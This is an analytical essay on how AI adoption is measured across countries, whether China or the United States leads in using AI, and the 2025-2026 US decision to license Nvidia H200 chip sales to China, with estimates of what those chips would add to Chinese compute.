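Across the software industry, better AI tools have so far increased the writing of code much more than the release of software. Demirer and colleagues found that autocomplete alone raised commits by 36 per cent and releases by 10 per cent. With agents added, commits rose by 180 per cent and releases by 30 per cent. Releases therefore rose more than a quarter as much as commits with autocomplete alone, but only a sixth as much once agents were added.

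## Which countries use AI most, and how is that measured?

The most widely quoted comparison of countries puts the United Arab Emirates (UAE) first in the use of generative AI, Singapore second and the United States 21st. China is level with Guatemala and Peru. If this is right, the United States, which has the best models, is only moderately good at getting people to use them, and China is worse despite its reputation for putting AI to work. But the ranking depends on what one company can observe of people's computers, and other measures give different results.

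### What the measures count

The ranking comes from Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) and its later updates, which estimate the share of people in each country who use AI. Anthropic's Economic Index tracks how customers around the world use its model, Claude. Eurostat, the European Union's statistical office, and national statistical offices survey firms. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, compiles such surveys. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) and Oxford Insights, a British consultancy, score how well prepared countries are for AI.

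| Type of measure | Example | What it counts | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| User shares | Microsoft's diffusion reports | People who used a generative AI product | Hours of use, AI built into other software |
| One company's customers | Anthropic's Economic Index | Use of Claude, by country and task | People who use other companies' models |
| Official surveys of firms | Eurostat and national offices | Firms that report using AI | How much they use it, and staff who use it without telling anyone |
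| Readiness indices | IMF, Oxford Insights | Conditions that should help adoption, such as skills and internet access | Whether anyone actually uses AI |

Anthropic does not offer Claude in China, so its index is almost no help in comparing China with other countries. Surveys of firms are also hard to compare across borders because they cover firms of different sizes, and large firms are more likely to use AI, as the US Census Bureau's figures weighted by employment showed. Eurostat leaves out firms with fewer than ten people, while the Census Bureau includes employers of any size.

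A readiness index is closer to a forecast of AI use than to a measurement of it. A country with fast internet and many engineers scores well even if its firms have hardly begun to use AI. Ding's ranking of China's diffusion capacity is also closer to a forecast.

### How Microsoft builds its index

Microsoft estimates the share of people aged 15 to 64 in each country who used a generative AI product during a given period. It starts by combining and anonymizing activity records from Windows computers. There are more than a billion of these computers, according to Campus Technology's *AI Adoption Is Surging, but Infrastructure and Language Gaps Persist* (2026). Microsoft then adjusts for people who use phones or other kinds of computer, for how many people are online, and for population size.

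A simplified example shows how much the adjustments matter. Suppose a country has ten million people of working age, 80 per cent of whom are online, and 30 per cent of its Windows users use AI. If everyone else online uses AI at the same rate, the country has 10 × 0.8 × 0.3 = 2.4 million AI users, or 24 per cent. But if half of the people online have only a phone, and are half as likely to use AI as Windows users are, the share is 18 per cent. Because the Windows records don't include those phones, Microsoft has to estimate how many of their owners use AI. The estimate is least certain in poor countries, where many people have only a phone.

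The amount of use needed to count as a user is also unclear. Info Data's *A livello globale, il 17,8% degli adulti in età lavorativa utilizza l'intelligenza* (2026), an analysis in an Italian newspaper, describes users as people who spend at least 90 minutes a month with AI. Microsoft's own definition requires only that a person used an AI product during the period. The 90 minutes probably refer to all activity that Microsoft tracks on a device, in which case a single question to a chatbot could be enough to count as a user.

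Countries with too little data for their own estimate receive a regional average, according to Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age population using selected generative AI tools* (2026). In Microsoft's table, for example, twelve West African countries, from Nigeria to Guinea-Bissau, have the same three values: 8.7 per cent in the first half of 2025, 9.3 in the second half and 10.1 in early 2026. The index therefore cannot show whether AI use differs between Nigeria and Ghana.

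Our World in Data also notes that the index covers only selected AI websites and apps. It leaves out AI built into office programs and business systems, which may be how most employees eventually use the technology. A firm that runs an open-weight model on its own servers would also be hard to detect, since its staff never visit an AI company's website.

These omissions may explain why the index is low even for the United States. Microsoft put American use at 26.3 per cent in the first half of 2025, but a survey in August 2024 had already found that 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI. People may exaggerate in surveys, and this one may have counted occasional users whom Microsoft misses. Still, with a gap this large in the country with the best data, the index isn't precise enough to distinguish between countries a few points apart, though it may be, as Microsoft says, the strongest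 cross-country measure available today.

### The latest figures

The values for April to June 2026 come from two news reports. The National's *UAE pulls ahead in global ranking on AI adoption* (2026) has the figure for the UAE, and the Chinese technology site IT之家's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026) has the others.

| | January to June 2025 | January to March 2026 | April to June 2026 |
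|---|---|---|---|
| UAE | 59.4% | 70.1% | 73.3% |
| Singapore | 58.6% | 63.4% | 64.3% |
| South Korea | 25.9% | 37.1% | 40.6% |
| United States | 26.3% | 31.3% | 33.0% |
| Japan | 16.7% | 22.5% | 24.7% |
| World | 15.1% | 17.8% | 18.8% |

AI use is close to 50 per cent in Norway, Ireland and France. None of the leading users except perhaps France builds models near the frontier, so a country does not need its own frontier model to have many users. Microsoft's *United States AI adoption shows steady growth, but distribution remains uneven* similarly contrasts American leadership in innovation with the country's 21st place in use.

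One explanation, which Info Data takes from the Microsoft report, is that AI spreads less easily through a very large workforce than through a small, centralised economy such as Singapore. But size cannot be the main reason, because France and Britain, both large countries with millions of small firms, had adoption rates of 47.8 and 42.2 per cent in early 2026.

South Korea's rise is more informative. Its share grew by more than half in about a year, which Microsoft links to GPT-5, a model much better in Korean than earlier ones. Models have improved in Japanese too. On a standard test of general knowledge, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 70 per cent in English and 50 in Japanese, while the later GPT-4o scored 89 and 80. On a harder test, GPT-5's scores in the two languages differed by only two points. The timing is not proof, since other things changed in both countries, but it suggests that progress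 at the frontier can bring in users quickly. Here an American company made the better models and many of the new users were in Asia, so the progress increased diffusion without giving the United States a special advantage in adoption.

AI use is growing at similar relative rates in the richer Global North and the poorer Global South, though the gap in percentage points is still widening. Microsoft's warning that adoption is growing more than twice as fast in the North is true in percentage points. In early 2026 the North gained 2.8 points and the South 1.3. But the North started from a much higher level, so use rose by about 11 per cent there and 9 per cent in the South. In the following quarter, use grew by about 5 per cent in both, reaching 28.8 per cent in the North and 16.2 per cent in the South.

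### Share of people or number of people?

In November 2025 Microsoft reported that 26.3 per cent of working-age Americans and 15.4 per cent of working-age Chinese used AI. *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race*, an analysis by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), an American think tank, converts these shares into 57.9 million American users and 150.4 million Chinese users. China therefore had 2.6 times as many users, although the usage rate was 1.7 times as high in the United States.

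Those numbers imply working-age populations of about 220 million in the United States and 977 million in China. At the early 2026 shares of 31.3 and 16.4 per cent, the United States would have 69 million users and China 160 million. To match China's total, the United States would need 73 per cent of its working-age people to use AI, which is the rate in the UAE.

For economic growth, the share of people who use AI matters more than the total number. Suppose that AI makes each user 5 per cent more productive and that all users have jobs. With the November shares, American output would rise by 1.3 per cent and Chinese output by 0.8 per cent, even though China has more users. Each user would also add more output in the richer country. If an average American worker produces four times as much as an average Chinese worker, 58 million American users would add as much as 232 million Chinese users.

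The total matters for other reasons, since developers learn from what their users do and a larger home market can bring in more revenue. CSIS suggests that the volume of use in China could lead to advances in narrow fields. Neither number is a good guide to military strength, because an army's use of AI does not depend on how many civilians use chatbots.

Both calculations assume that Microsoft's figure for China is roughly right, but there is good reason to think it is far too low. China's share rose by only 0.1 percentage points in early 2026, while nearly every other country in the top hundred gained at least half a point. Our World in Data warns that coverage is limited in parts of China, as well as in Russia and Iran. Microsoft's *Global AI adoption in 2025* reports that DeepSeek has its strongest adoption in those three countries and in Cuba and Belarus, so the index is least reliable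 where people are most likely to use a non-American model.

A single app shows how large the error could be. A chatbot from ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, has about 380 million monthly users, according to 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips*, a podcast transcript from December 2026. Microsoft's figure implies 160 million AI users in all of China earlier in the year. If all 380 million were working-age people in China, they would make up 39 per cent of that group, more than the American share of 33 per cent.

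That comparison overstates Chinese use, because a company's count of monthly users can include children, pensioners and people who opened the app once, and because the app had months longer to grow. But even if only half of the app's users counted under Microsoft's method, the true Chinese share would be higher than the published one, without adding any other app's users. The index therefore cannot show whether Americans or Chinese people are more likely to use AI.

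### Is China ahead in the real economy?

Many observers think China is much better than the United States at putting AI to use. Kevin Rudd, a former Australian prime minister and a specialist on China, told a conference in October 2026 that China was many steps ahead in bringing AI into the real economy. That summer, the Council on Foreign Relations released a podcast episode titled *The U.S. Is Good at Building AI, but Bad at Using It*. CSIS reports that Eric Schmidt, who helped write *Superintelligence Strategy*, and Selina Xu have argued that AGI distracts American technology firms while Chinese firms concentrate on near-term applications.

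Supporters of this view often point to how Chinese institutions work together. The Freedom Frequency's *America and China* (November 2026) credits China with "better joined-up efforts to integrate AI throughout its economy" and a clear focus on manufacturing. It also cites a Stanford survey in which 84 per cent of Chinese respondents were optimistic about AI, more than double the American share. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's Platform Economy Is an AI Deployment Engine* discusses super apps, which combine services such as messaging, shopping and payments. An AI agent inside one of them could choose a product, order it and pay without leaving the app, while an agent in the United States has to work across many companies' websites. Part of this advantage is still unrealised, because Tencent and Alibaba have kept their apps closed to each other and regulators might have to make them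 cooperate.

An article in *Foreign Affairs* in November 2026, which the Azerbaijani news site Minval published in Russian, argues that, contrary to the usual view, the United States has the decisive advantage in adoption. Its main example is China's uptake of DeepSeek's technology after the release of R1. In early 2025 the international press reported that Chinese state enterprises, hospitals and local governments were rapidly adopting it. Some months later, analysts found that the deployments were shallow, limited and slow. Institutions had mostly bought bulky all-in-one machines that ran the model separately from their everyday software.

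Small hospitals had a more basic difficulty. Many had no system for collecting patients' histories, test results and prescriptions in a form that a model could use to produce advice, and some, especially in the countryside, still kept records on paper. Where electronic records existed, they were often incomplete and kept to different standards. In the United States, 95 per cent of doctors use electronic records, so hospitals could add AI for treatment advice, risk prediction and billing to systems they already had.

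These deployments are a good example of adoption without much diffusion. A survey would have counted a hospital with one of these machines as a user of AI. The deployments also weaken the Stimson Center's claim that industrial policy has brought AI into Chinese hospitals. They don't refute it, because the article gives no count of hospitals and the worst difficulties were in small ones. A connection to patient records doesn't guarantee good results either. Epic's sepsis tool failed in American hospitals that had this kind of record system.

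The *Foreign Affairs* article extends the argument to the whole economy. Like Ding, it cites the American lead in cloud computing. It adds that the American market for business software, such as programs that keep track of customers, is about ten times the size of China's. The article predicts that small firms will get AI mainly through such software, because they want a standard product that someone else installs and updates. It contrasts this software with OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent that caused great excitement in China in January 2026 before security flaws and weak performance limited its spread. *The Wire China* quotes Ding as giving a simpler cause, which is that firms in richer countries have more money to spend on software.

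The article also updates Ding's count of universities whose researchers publish at leading AI conferences. In 2023 and 2024 there were 150 in the United States and 38 in China. The gap has narrowed a little since his earlier count but is still wide.

This is a plausible account of why Chinese offices might be slow to adopt AI, but most of its evidence is about readiness rather than use. Cloud computing makes it easier for a firm to adopt AI, but firms that use it may not have done so. Some of the evidence is also old, including a 2022 index of cloud services that placed the United States 17th of 76 countries and China in the bottom half, and data from 2015 to 2019 on joint research by universities and companies. Chinese firms could also skip some of the older software, much as Chinese shoppers adopted mobile payments without first getting credit cards.

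Direct surveys of firms give different results. CSIS compares a July 2024 survey by the software company SAS and Coleman Parkes Research with a March 2025 survey by McKinsey. In the first, 83 per cent of Chinese organisations and 65 per cent of American ones used generative AI, although a slightly larger share of the American ones had fully implemented it. In the second, the shares were almost equal, at 56 per cent in Greater China and 57 per cent in North America. Depending on the source, China was 18 points ahead or about level among firms, and 11 points behind among individuals.

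The McKinsey figures are also easy to misread. In Greater China, 25 per cent of respondents used AI regularly only for work and 31 per cent used it both at work and in private. In North America the figures were 15 and 42 per cent. Total use at work was therefore nearly equal, at 56 per cent in Greater China and 57 per cent in North America, although the work-only figures alone would suggest that Greater China is ahead. CSIS infers that people in Greater China use AI more outside work, but these figures suggest the opposite.

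Revenue is also an unreliable measure of national AI use. According to 80,000 Hours, the six leading Chinese AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn. But the American companies sell worldwide, and the Chinese ones charge less and give many models away. A factory that downloads an open-weight model uses AI without adding to any AI company's revenue. American companies also download Chinese models, so some American adoption depends on Chinese developers.

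### Robots and factories

The strongest evidence that China uses AI most comes from its factories. CSIS reports that China had 2,027,200 factory robots in operation in 2024, more than five times the 393,700 in the United States. Robots are easier to count than AI users, and a firm that buys a robot has usually changed how it works.

China also has far more people. CSIS's figures imply that it had about 21 robots for every 10,000 working-age people and the United States had 18, which shrinks China's lead to about 16 per cent. But the total matters more for robots than for chatbots. A country that wants to produce drones or ships in large numbers needs a lot of automated capacity, whatever the size of its population, and Ding himself expects military benefits from AI to go to countries with a strong industrial base.

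Many factory robots repeat fixed movements and use little or no AI, so the robot count mainly measures automation. It does show that China has more places where manufacturers could use AI in physical work, and more engineers with experience running robots. If developers build robots that can handle unfamiliar tasks, China will probably be able to deploy them faster.

Rudd's claim therefore seems too broad. China has a large lead in industrial automation and may have caught up in consumer use, while the United States probably leads in office work and business software. Qian writes in ChinaTalk that claims of a general Chinese advantage often result from "mistaking ambitions as achievements" and from treating a few examples as typical of the whole country. The hospitals are also only a few examples, so the same caution applies to them. Both sides would have better evidence if a survey asked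 workers in the two countries the same questions about how many hours they work with AI's help and what they produce in that time.

### What high use has brought the UAE and Singapore

Much of the UAE's growth in AI use has followed a government effort to bring AI into offices and schools. The National reports that 35,000 government employees in Abu Dhabi have access to Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant. The UAE is therefore a useful test of the diffusion-centric view, because if wide use alone made a country stronger, the benefits should appear there first.

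So far the evidence is mostly about use. In Gulf News' *70% of UAE workers use AI*, Amr Kamel, who runs Microsoft's business in the country, says that people have already adopted AI and that "the more interesting question" is what businesses do with it. He expects larger gains when companies redesign whole processes, such as everything a bank does for a new customer, and says these gains will come over the next two or three years. Narayanan and Kapoor would predict this. Kamel's view is also notable because he sells the tools and would have good reason to advertise higher productivity if he could point to it.

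Xinhua's *Singapore workers among world's most active AI users* (2026) reports on a Microsoft survey of workers, in which 66 per cent of AI users in Singapore say they produce work they could not have created a year earlier, compared with 58 per cent worldwide. These workers were judging their own output, and new kinds of work are not necessarily valuable. Only 24 per cent think their leaders clearly agree on an AI strategy, slightly below the world average of 26 per cent. Singapore's share of users is more than three times the world's, but its organisations seem no better prepared to use AI than those elsewhere.

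High use has not made either country a great power. The UAE has roughly eleven million inhabitants, so even if 73 per cent of them used AI, that would be about eight million people, a ninth of the number of users in the United States. A small country can become richer by using AI well, and may gain some influence as a customer or investor, but only a large one can turn high use into power on the scale of the United States or China.

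## Should the United States sell AI chips to China?

China has the people and factories to turn AI into national power on a large scale, but it is short of advanced chips, and American companies design the best ones. In December 2025 President Trump decided to let China buy some of them. Over the next year his government approved the sale of almost 880,000, but the Chinese government let only a small share into the mainland, and Nvidia stopped shipping them.

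### How the rules define a restricted chip

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that writes export controls, measures chips by total processing performance, or TPP. A chip's TPP is the number of operations it can do in a second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Chips handle shorter numbers faster, so including the length makes different chips comparable. Nvidia's H200 can do about 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is 1,979 × 8, or about 15,800.

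Under the October 2022 rule, a chip needed a licence for China if its total processing performance (TPP) was at least 4,800 and it could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second. Nvidia avoided this requirement with the A800 and H800, which processed data as fast as the restricted chips but had slower connections. DeepSeek used 2,048 H800s to train its V3 model, from which it developed R1. In October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) removed the connection test, so any chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more needed a licence. It also set lower limits for chips that pack a lot of processing into a small area, because developers could otherwise have combined many small chips into a fast system.

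Nvidia designed the H20 to fit under these limits. It took a chip from its Hopper generation, which also includes the H200, and switched off much of the processing circuitry until the TPP was 2,368, below the lowest limit of 2,400 for a chip of that density. But the rule did not limit memory speed, and the H20 could read its memory faster than the H100, the chip that American developers were buying at the time.

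### Why memory matters

A language model writes one token, or short piece of text, at a time, and for each token the chip must read the model's parameters from memory. For a model with 70 billion one-byte parameters, that is 70 gigabytes per token. The H20 can read 4,000 gigabytes a second, enough for about 57 tokens. Its processors could do the arithmetic for about 2,100 tokens in that time, so with a single user they spend nearly all their time waiting for data.

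A chip that serves many users at once can read the model's weights from memory once and use them for all of those users, so processing speed matters more. But each user's conversation also takes up memory, so a chip with little memory can serve only a few users at a time.

The manufacturers' specifications give these approximate figures:

| Chip | TPP | Memory (gigabytes) | Memory speed (terabytes a second) | US policy on sales to China |
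|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | 2,400 | 96 | 4.0 | Allowed again since July 2025 |
| Nvidia H200 | 15,800 | 141 | 4.8 | Case by case since January 2026 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,900 | 256 | 6.0 | Case by case since January 2026 |
| Nvidia B300 | 60,000 | 288 | 8.0 | Not allowed |
| Nvidia Rubin | 200,000 | 288 | 22 | Not allowed |
| Huawei Ascend 950DT (forthcoming) | 8,000 | 144 | 4.0 | Chinese-made |

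The scores for the B300, Rubin and Ascend chips assume 4-bit numbers, the format in which these chips do the most operations. With longer numbers, the newest Nvidia chips have a smaller advantage over the H200.

The H200 has nearly seven times the H20's processing speed, close to the roughly sixfold difference reported in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia disputes allegation it is preparing a custom version of Groq* (2026), but its memory is only 1.2 times as fast. The H20 was therefore weak for training large models but good for running them. A government that cared only about the frontier lead could accept selling China the H20, because the chip's limits slowed Chinese training more than Chinese use.

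That distinction between training and use has since become less clear. Post-training requires the model to generate many long answers, so a chip that runs models well also helps improve them.

### From the H20 to the H200

The Trump administration abandoned Biden's AI Diffusion rule in May 2025, four months after its publication, but BIS did not formally repeal most of it until November 2026, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

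The Trump administration halted H20 sales to China in April 2025 and reversed itself three months later (Becher 2025, *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*). John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House committee on China, objected that the H20 had played a significant role in the rise of companies like DeepSeek, Wccftech reported. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on a different chip, the H800, so his claim is more plausible about running DeepSeek's models than about training V3.

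In August 2025 Nvidia and its American competitor AMD agreed to give the US government 15 per cent of their revenue from the chips they had designed for China. According to a Tom's Hardware article that SoylentNews reposted, the Chinese government then stopped its largest technology companies from buying some of these chips, saying that domestic ones were now as good. Nvidia's share of the Chinese market fell from a high of 95 per cent to practically nothing.

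Nvidia was also working on the B30A, which would have been about half as fast as the B300 but still faster than the H200. Trump considered allowing a weaker chip from the B300's Blackwell generation but chose the H200 instead, according to Newsmax's *US Review May Mean Advanced Nvidia AI Chip Sales to China* (2025). He announced the decision on 8 December 2025, with a 25 per cent fee for the government. Republic World's *Trump’s Approval of Nvidia’s Advanced AI Chip Sales to China* (2025) reports his complaint that the Biden administration had made American companies spend billions on "degraded" products that nobody wanted.

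BIS carried out the decision on 15 January 2026 through the rule *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*. Officials previously presumed they would refuse a licence, but they now review applications case by case for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. AMD's MI325X is just under the TPP limit, while the B300 exceeds both limits.

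The main conditions, as Financial Express (2026) lists them, are:

- Shipments to China and Macau may not exceed half the quantity that the seller ships to American customers for use at home.
- The sales may not reduce the production capacity available to American customers.
- Chinese buyers must have procedures for complying with export rules, including customer screening.
- An independent laboratory in the United States must test the chips.
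- The government collects a 25 per cent tariff.

A factory in Taiwan makes the chips, which then go to the United States for testing before they are shipped to China. The government charges the tariff when they enter the United States, which avoids the constitutional ban on taxing exports. The easier policy covers only this route. According to the law firm Covington's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy* (2026), officials still presume they will deny requests to send the same chips to China from a third country.

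Many in Congress disliked the new policy. That month the House Foreign Affairs Committee voted 42 to 2 to advance a bill by its chairman, Brian Mast, to restrict chip exports, according to Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* (2026). Axios' *GOP effort to thwart chip sales to China gains steam* (2026) reports that Mast's AI Overwatch Act would let Congress block such sales. The administration answered that the chips were generations behind the latest technology.

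The H200 is older than the best American chips, but it has about twice the total processing performance (TPP) of Huawei's forthcoming Ascend 950DT. Developers can also reach a given amount of compute by using more of an older chip. Four H200s slightly exceed one B300 in TPP, though they use more electricity, which China has in abundance. The number of chips therefore matters about as much as their generation.

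### Would sales make China dependent?

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December that the United States would benefit most if other countries built their AI on American technology (*Statement of Jensen Huang*, 2026). Developers write much of their software for Nvidia's chips, and moving it to Huawei's takes time and money. If Chinese companies keep buying from Nvidia, they have less reason to switch, and the United States keeps some influence over them. Louis-Vincent Gave, who runs the financial firm Gavekal, compares this strategy to a drug dealer's, according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US* (2026).

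Dependence on American chips would give the United States less leverage over China than a gas supplier has over its customers. Customers run out of gas soon after a cutoff, but chips keep working for years after sales stop. A sudden ban would slow Chinese companies' expansion but leave their existing chips running. The threat of a ban would be strongest against a buyer whose needs were growing quickly or whose chips were wearing out.

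Amodei rejects the strategy because he thinks China will develop its own chips whatever the United States does. He wrote in January 2026 that this will take many years and that American sales would give China "a big boost" in the meantime. The Chinese government's conduct supports his view that China will develop its own chips regardless. When Trump allowed H200 exports to China, officials in Beijing asked Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent how many they needed and considered making importers buy Chinese chips as well, according to Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened*. SoylentNews reported that officials were also expected to bar the army, sensitive government agencies, critical infrastructure and state-owned companies from using the H200.

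By rationing imports in this way, the Chinese government can use American chips for work that Chinese chips cannot yet do, while avoiding dependence on them where a cut-off would hurt most. Huang's strategy needs that government's cooperation, but the government understands the strategy's purpose and has said it wants to be self-reliant.

### Would sales slow Huawei?

David Sacks, who led White House AI policy, and others in the administration argued that selling American chips to China would discourage Huawei from trying as hard to catch up with Nvidia and AMD. Trump likewise said sales would reduce demand for Chinese chips. Huang says a ban would protect Chinese chipmakers from competition and make them stronger abroad.

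The effect of American chip sales on Huawei depends on whether Huawei is short of customers or production capacity. Suppose Chinese companies want three million chips a year and Chinese factories can make one million. If American companies sell another 900,000, the Chinese factories still sell everything they make. American sales would take customers from them only if the factories could make more than 2.1 million chips a year.

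Chinese chipmakers still seem to be short of capacity. In six months, American companies asked for permission to ship 3.4 million chips to China. Some applications may have been optimistic, but they would be hard to explain if Chinese factories could meet demand. The United States also restricts sales of chipmaking machines and fast memory, so Huawei cannot turn extra revenue into more chips as easily as an American company could. Secretary of State Marco Rubio told a Senate committee in June 2026 that the controls on chipmaking equipment were crucial to keeping the American lead. One can support those controls and still favour selling chips. For now, the controls also make chip sales less likely to hurt Huawei.

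Export bans have probably encouraged Chinese chipmakers to some extent. Tom's Hardware reports that Chinese firms worked harder on their own AI chips after the first bans in 2022, and that Huawei made significant progress with its Ascend 910C. But the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* notes that China already had policies to promote self-reliance and to restrict foreign companies as Chinese ones became more capable, so it is hard to tell how much of Huawei's progress would have happened without the bans. A large customer has more reason to help Huawei fix its software when Nvidia's chips are unavailable, so a ban may speed up Huawei's learning even when it cannot increase production.

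The 25 per cent tariff also makes it harder to undercut Huawei. If Nvidia passed all of it on to customers, a chip that would have cost $25,000 would cost $31,250. If Nvidia absorbed the tariff, it would have less reason to sell to China when customers elsewhere wanted the same production capacity.

Behind these arguments are different assumptions about where power comes from:

| Argument | What has to be true | View of power |
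|---|---|---|
| Sales keep China dependent on American technology | Buyers find it hard to switch, and the Chinese government lets them depend on imports | Closer to the diffusion-centric view, because supplying the technology that others use matters more than a few months' lead in models |
| Sales take customers from Huawei | Huawei is short of customers rather than production capacity | Lead-centric about chips, but less concerned about models |
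| Sales give China compute for frontier models | More chips shorten the Chinese lag, and the lag matters soon | Lead-centric |
| Sales strengthen the Chinese army | The army can make good use of models that already exist | Diffusion-centric, since it requires no frontier model |

At the December hearing, the committee's chairman, Tim Scott, said that "there will be a winner in the race to control machine intelligence" (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). If the race will have a single winner, even a small contribution to the rival's compute is dangerous. Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, focused on the Chinese military's use of American technology. Her argument would hold even without a race, because an army can run open-weight models on H200s.

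Huang told the senators that Americans should always get the most advanced chips first, and more of them than any other country. He and his critics therefore agree that the United States needs an advantage in compute, but they disagree about how large it has to be.

### Approvals, deliveries and a halt

On 19 November 2026, Mast released some licensing records that the government normally keeps confidential. BIS had approved 879,868 H200-class chips for China between December 2025 and May 2026, according to *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China* (Mathur, 2026). That was 26 per cent of the 3.4 million that companies had requested.

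The United States approved the sale of 150,000 AI chips to Tencent, 75,000 to Alibaba, 43,000 to Baidu and 4,000 to the carmaker BYD, according to The Straits Times' *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026). All four companies are on a Pentagon list of firms with alleged military backing, and their 272,000 chips make up 31 per cent of the total approved. According to Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China* (2026), Chris McGuire, a former White House official, called this share "astonishing" and doubted that officials had seriously reviewed the security risks. The Commerce Department responded that its January rule had added significant security requirements.

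These companies also run shops, games and car factories, so their place on the list does not show what they would do with the chips. Khaleej Times' *Nvidia lawyer says Chinese tech giants gave feedback to US* (2026) gives more specific evidence. It reports that a university with close ties to the Chinese army bought H200s in October 2026 despite being on an American export blacklist. The controls failed in that case, whether the university got the chips through a licensed buyer or a smuggler.

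Very few of the approved chips arrived at first. In March 2026 several news organisations reported that China had approved H200 imports, but by May none had been delivered. In July Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce official in charge of export controls, told Congress that the number shipped was still "trivial" (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*).

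ByteDance and Tencent received some of the first H200 deliveries that summer, after the Chinese government began to grant import licences case by case. The United States reportedly allowed each company to buy up to 100,000 chips, but the Chinese government required most of them to stay outside the mainland (James, 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*). Many would have to stay in Hong Kong, which does not have enough electricity to run them, according to the headline of Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China*.

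Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products to Chinese customers in the three months to 25 October 2026. Financial Express, citing Reuters, also reports that about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong pending permission to enter the mainland, and that several large internet companies had each obtained about 10,000.

The first two figures are hard to reconcile. At $25,000 a chip, an illustrative price, $2.4 billion would buy 96,000 chips, while 600,000 chips would cost $15 billion. Kessler had called deliveries trivial in July, so earlier sales cannot account for the difference. The 600,000 may include chips that companies had ordered or had licences for but had not yet bought. The revenue figure is more reliable because Nvidia had to report it to investors, and it suggests that Nvidia sold fewer than 100,000 chips that quarter.

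On 17 November Nvidia's Colette Kress announced that the company had stopped shipping licensed Hopper products to China. Nvidia has not explained why. Chinese import limits had made the business unattractive, and the company could easily afford to give up the $2.4 billion, which was about 2 per cent of its data-centre revenue that quarter.

Nvidia reinstated Huang 11 days after announcing his resignation. In testimony in early December, he defended sales within limits that protect national security, but no report since then indicates that shipments have resumed.

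This outcome is evidence against the dependence argument as a practical policy, because the Chinese government chose to go without most of the chips. It is weaker evidence about what large sales would do if China allowed them, because too few chips reached the mainland to show whether Chinese developers would abandon Huawei, or whether Huawei would slow down if they did.

### What would 880,000 chips add?

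Nobody has published a reliable total for China's compute, but Nvidia's sales allow a rough estimate. The company sold $107.6 billion of data-centre products in its latest quarter, slightly more than twice as much as a year earlier. If these sales had always doubled every year, its sales to date would total about 6.3 times the latest quarter's, or $680 billion. If $25,000 buys the processing speed of one H200, that is equivalent to about 27 million H200s. Suppose two-thirds of that, or 18 million, is in the United States. Parrack's estimate that the United States has nine times as much AI compute as China then implies that China has the equivalent of two million.

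Each step could be far off. The total is too high in that older chips gave less compute for the money, but it also leaves out chips made by Google, Huawei and others. The table therefore also includes totals half and twice as large. It assumes the United States starts with a nine-to-one advantage and treats every approved chip as an H200.

| China's compute before the sales, in H200s | Increase if all approved chips arrive | American advantage afterwards |
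|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 88% | 4.8 to 1 |
| 2 million | 44% | 6.3 to 1 |
| 4 million | 22% | 7.4 to 1 |

In the middle case, the approved chips would have increased Chinese compute by almost half but left the United States far ahead. If BIS had approved all 3.4 million chips and China had imported them, Chinese compute would have nearly tripled and the American advantage would have fallen to about 3.3 to 1. If China would have taken the chips, the officials' decision to refuse or hold back three-quarters of the requests mattered more than the decision to allow the H200.

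The value of 44 per cent more compute depends on how it is used. Parrack's estimates imply that research speed rises roughly with the square root of compute, so if Chinese developers used all the new chips for research, they would work about 20 per cent faster. That might shorten their lag by a month or two over a year. If they used the chips to run models instead, they could serve many more people and factories. The approved chips could therefore have done more to spread the use of AI in China than to narrow the frontier lead.

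The H200s actually sold to China will have little effect on its AI research. Even 96,000 H200s would add only about 5 per cent to a stock of two million and speed up research by 2 or 3 per cent. Estimates of the Chinese lag differ by several months, so such a small effect would be impossible to detect from them. The H200 sales will not explain any change in the lag over the coming year.

Smuggling adds to the Chinese total, though nobody knows by how much. Huang told the senators he believed smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia chips into China (Mollman and Feldman 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*). Republic World cites a *Financial Times* report that more than $1 billion of banned chips had entered the country. At $25,000 each, that would be about 40,000 chips, or fewer if smugglers charged more. This is far fewer than the approved 880,000, but buyers could get newer chips this way and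 faced none of the conditions on approved sales.

### Renting what China cannot buy

Chinese companies could also rent chips in other countries. The October 2023 rule banned exports of advanced chips to any company headquartered in China, even if the chips were going to another country. But the rule did not clearly apply when someone else owned the chips and rented out access to them, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became leading importers of American AI chips, and much of the compute went to Chinese customers.

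The option of renting chips abroad weakened the case for keeping the newest ones out of China. A Chinese developer who could rent Blackwell chips in Malaysia had most of the benefit of owning them, though the United States could still cut off the service. Renting gives the United States more leverage than selling, because the customer loses the compute when the contract ends.

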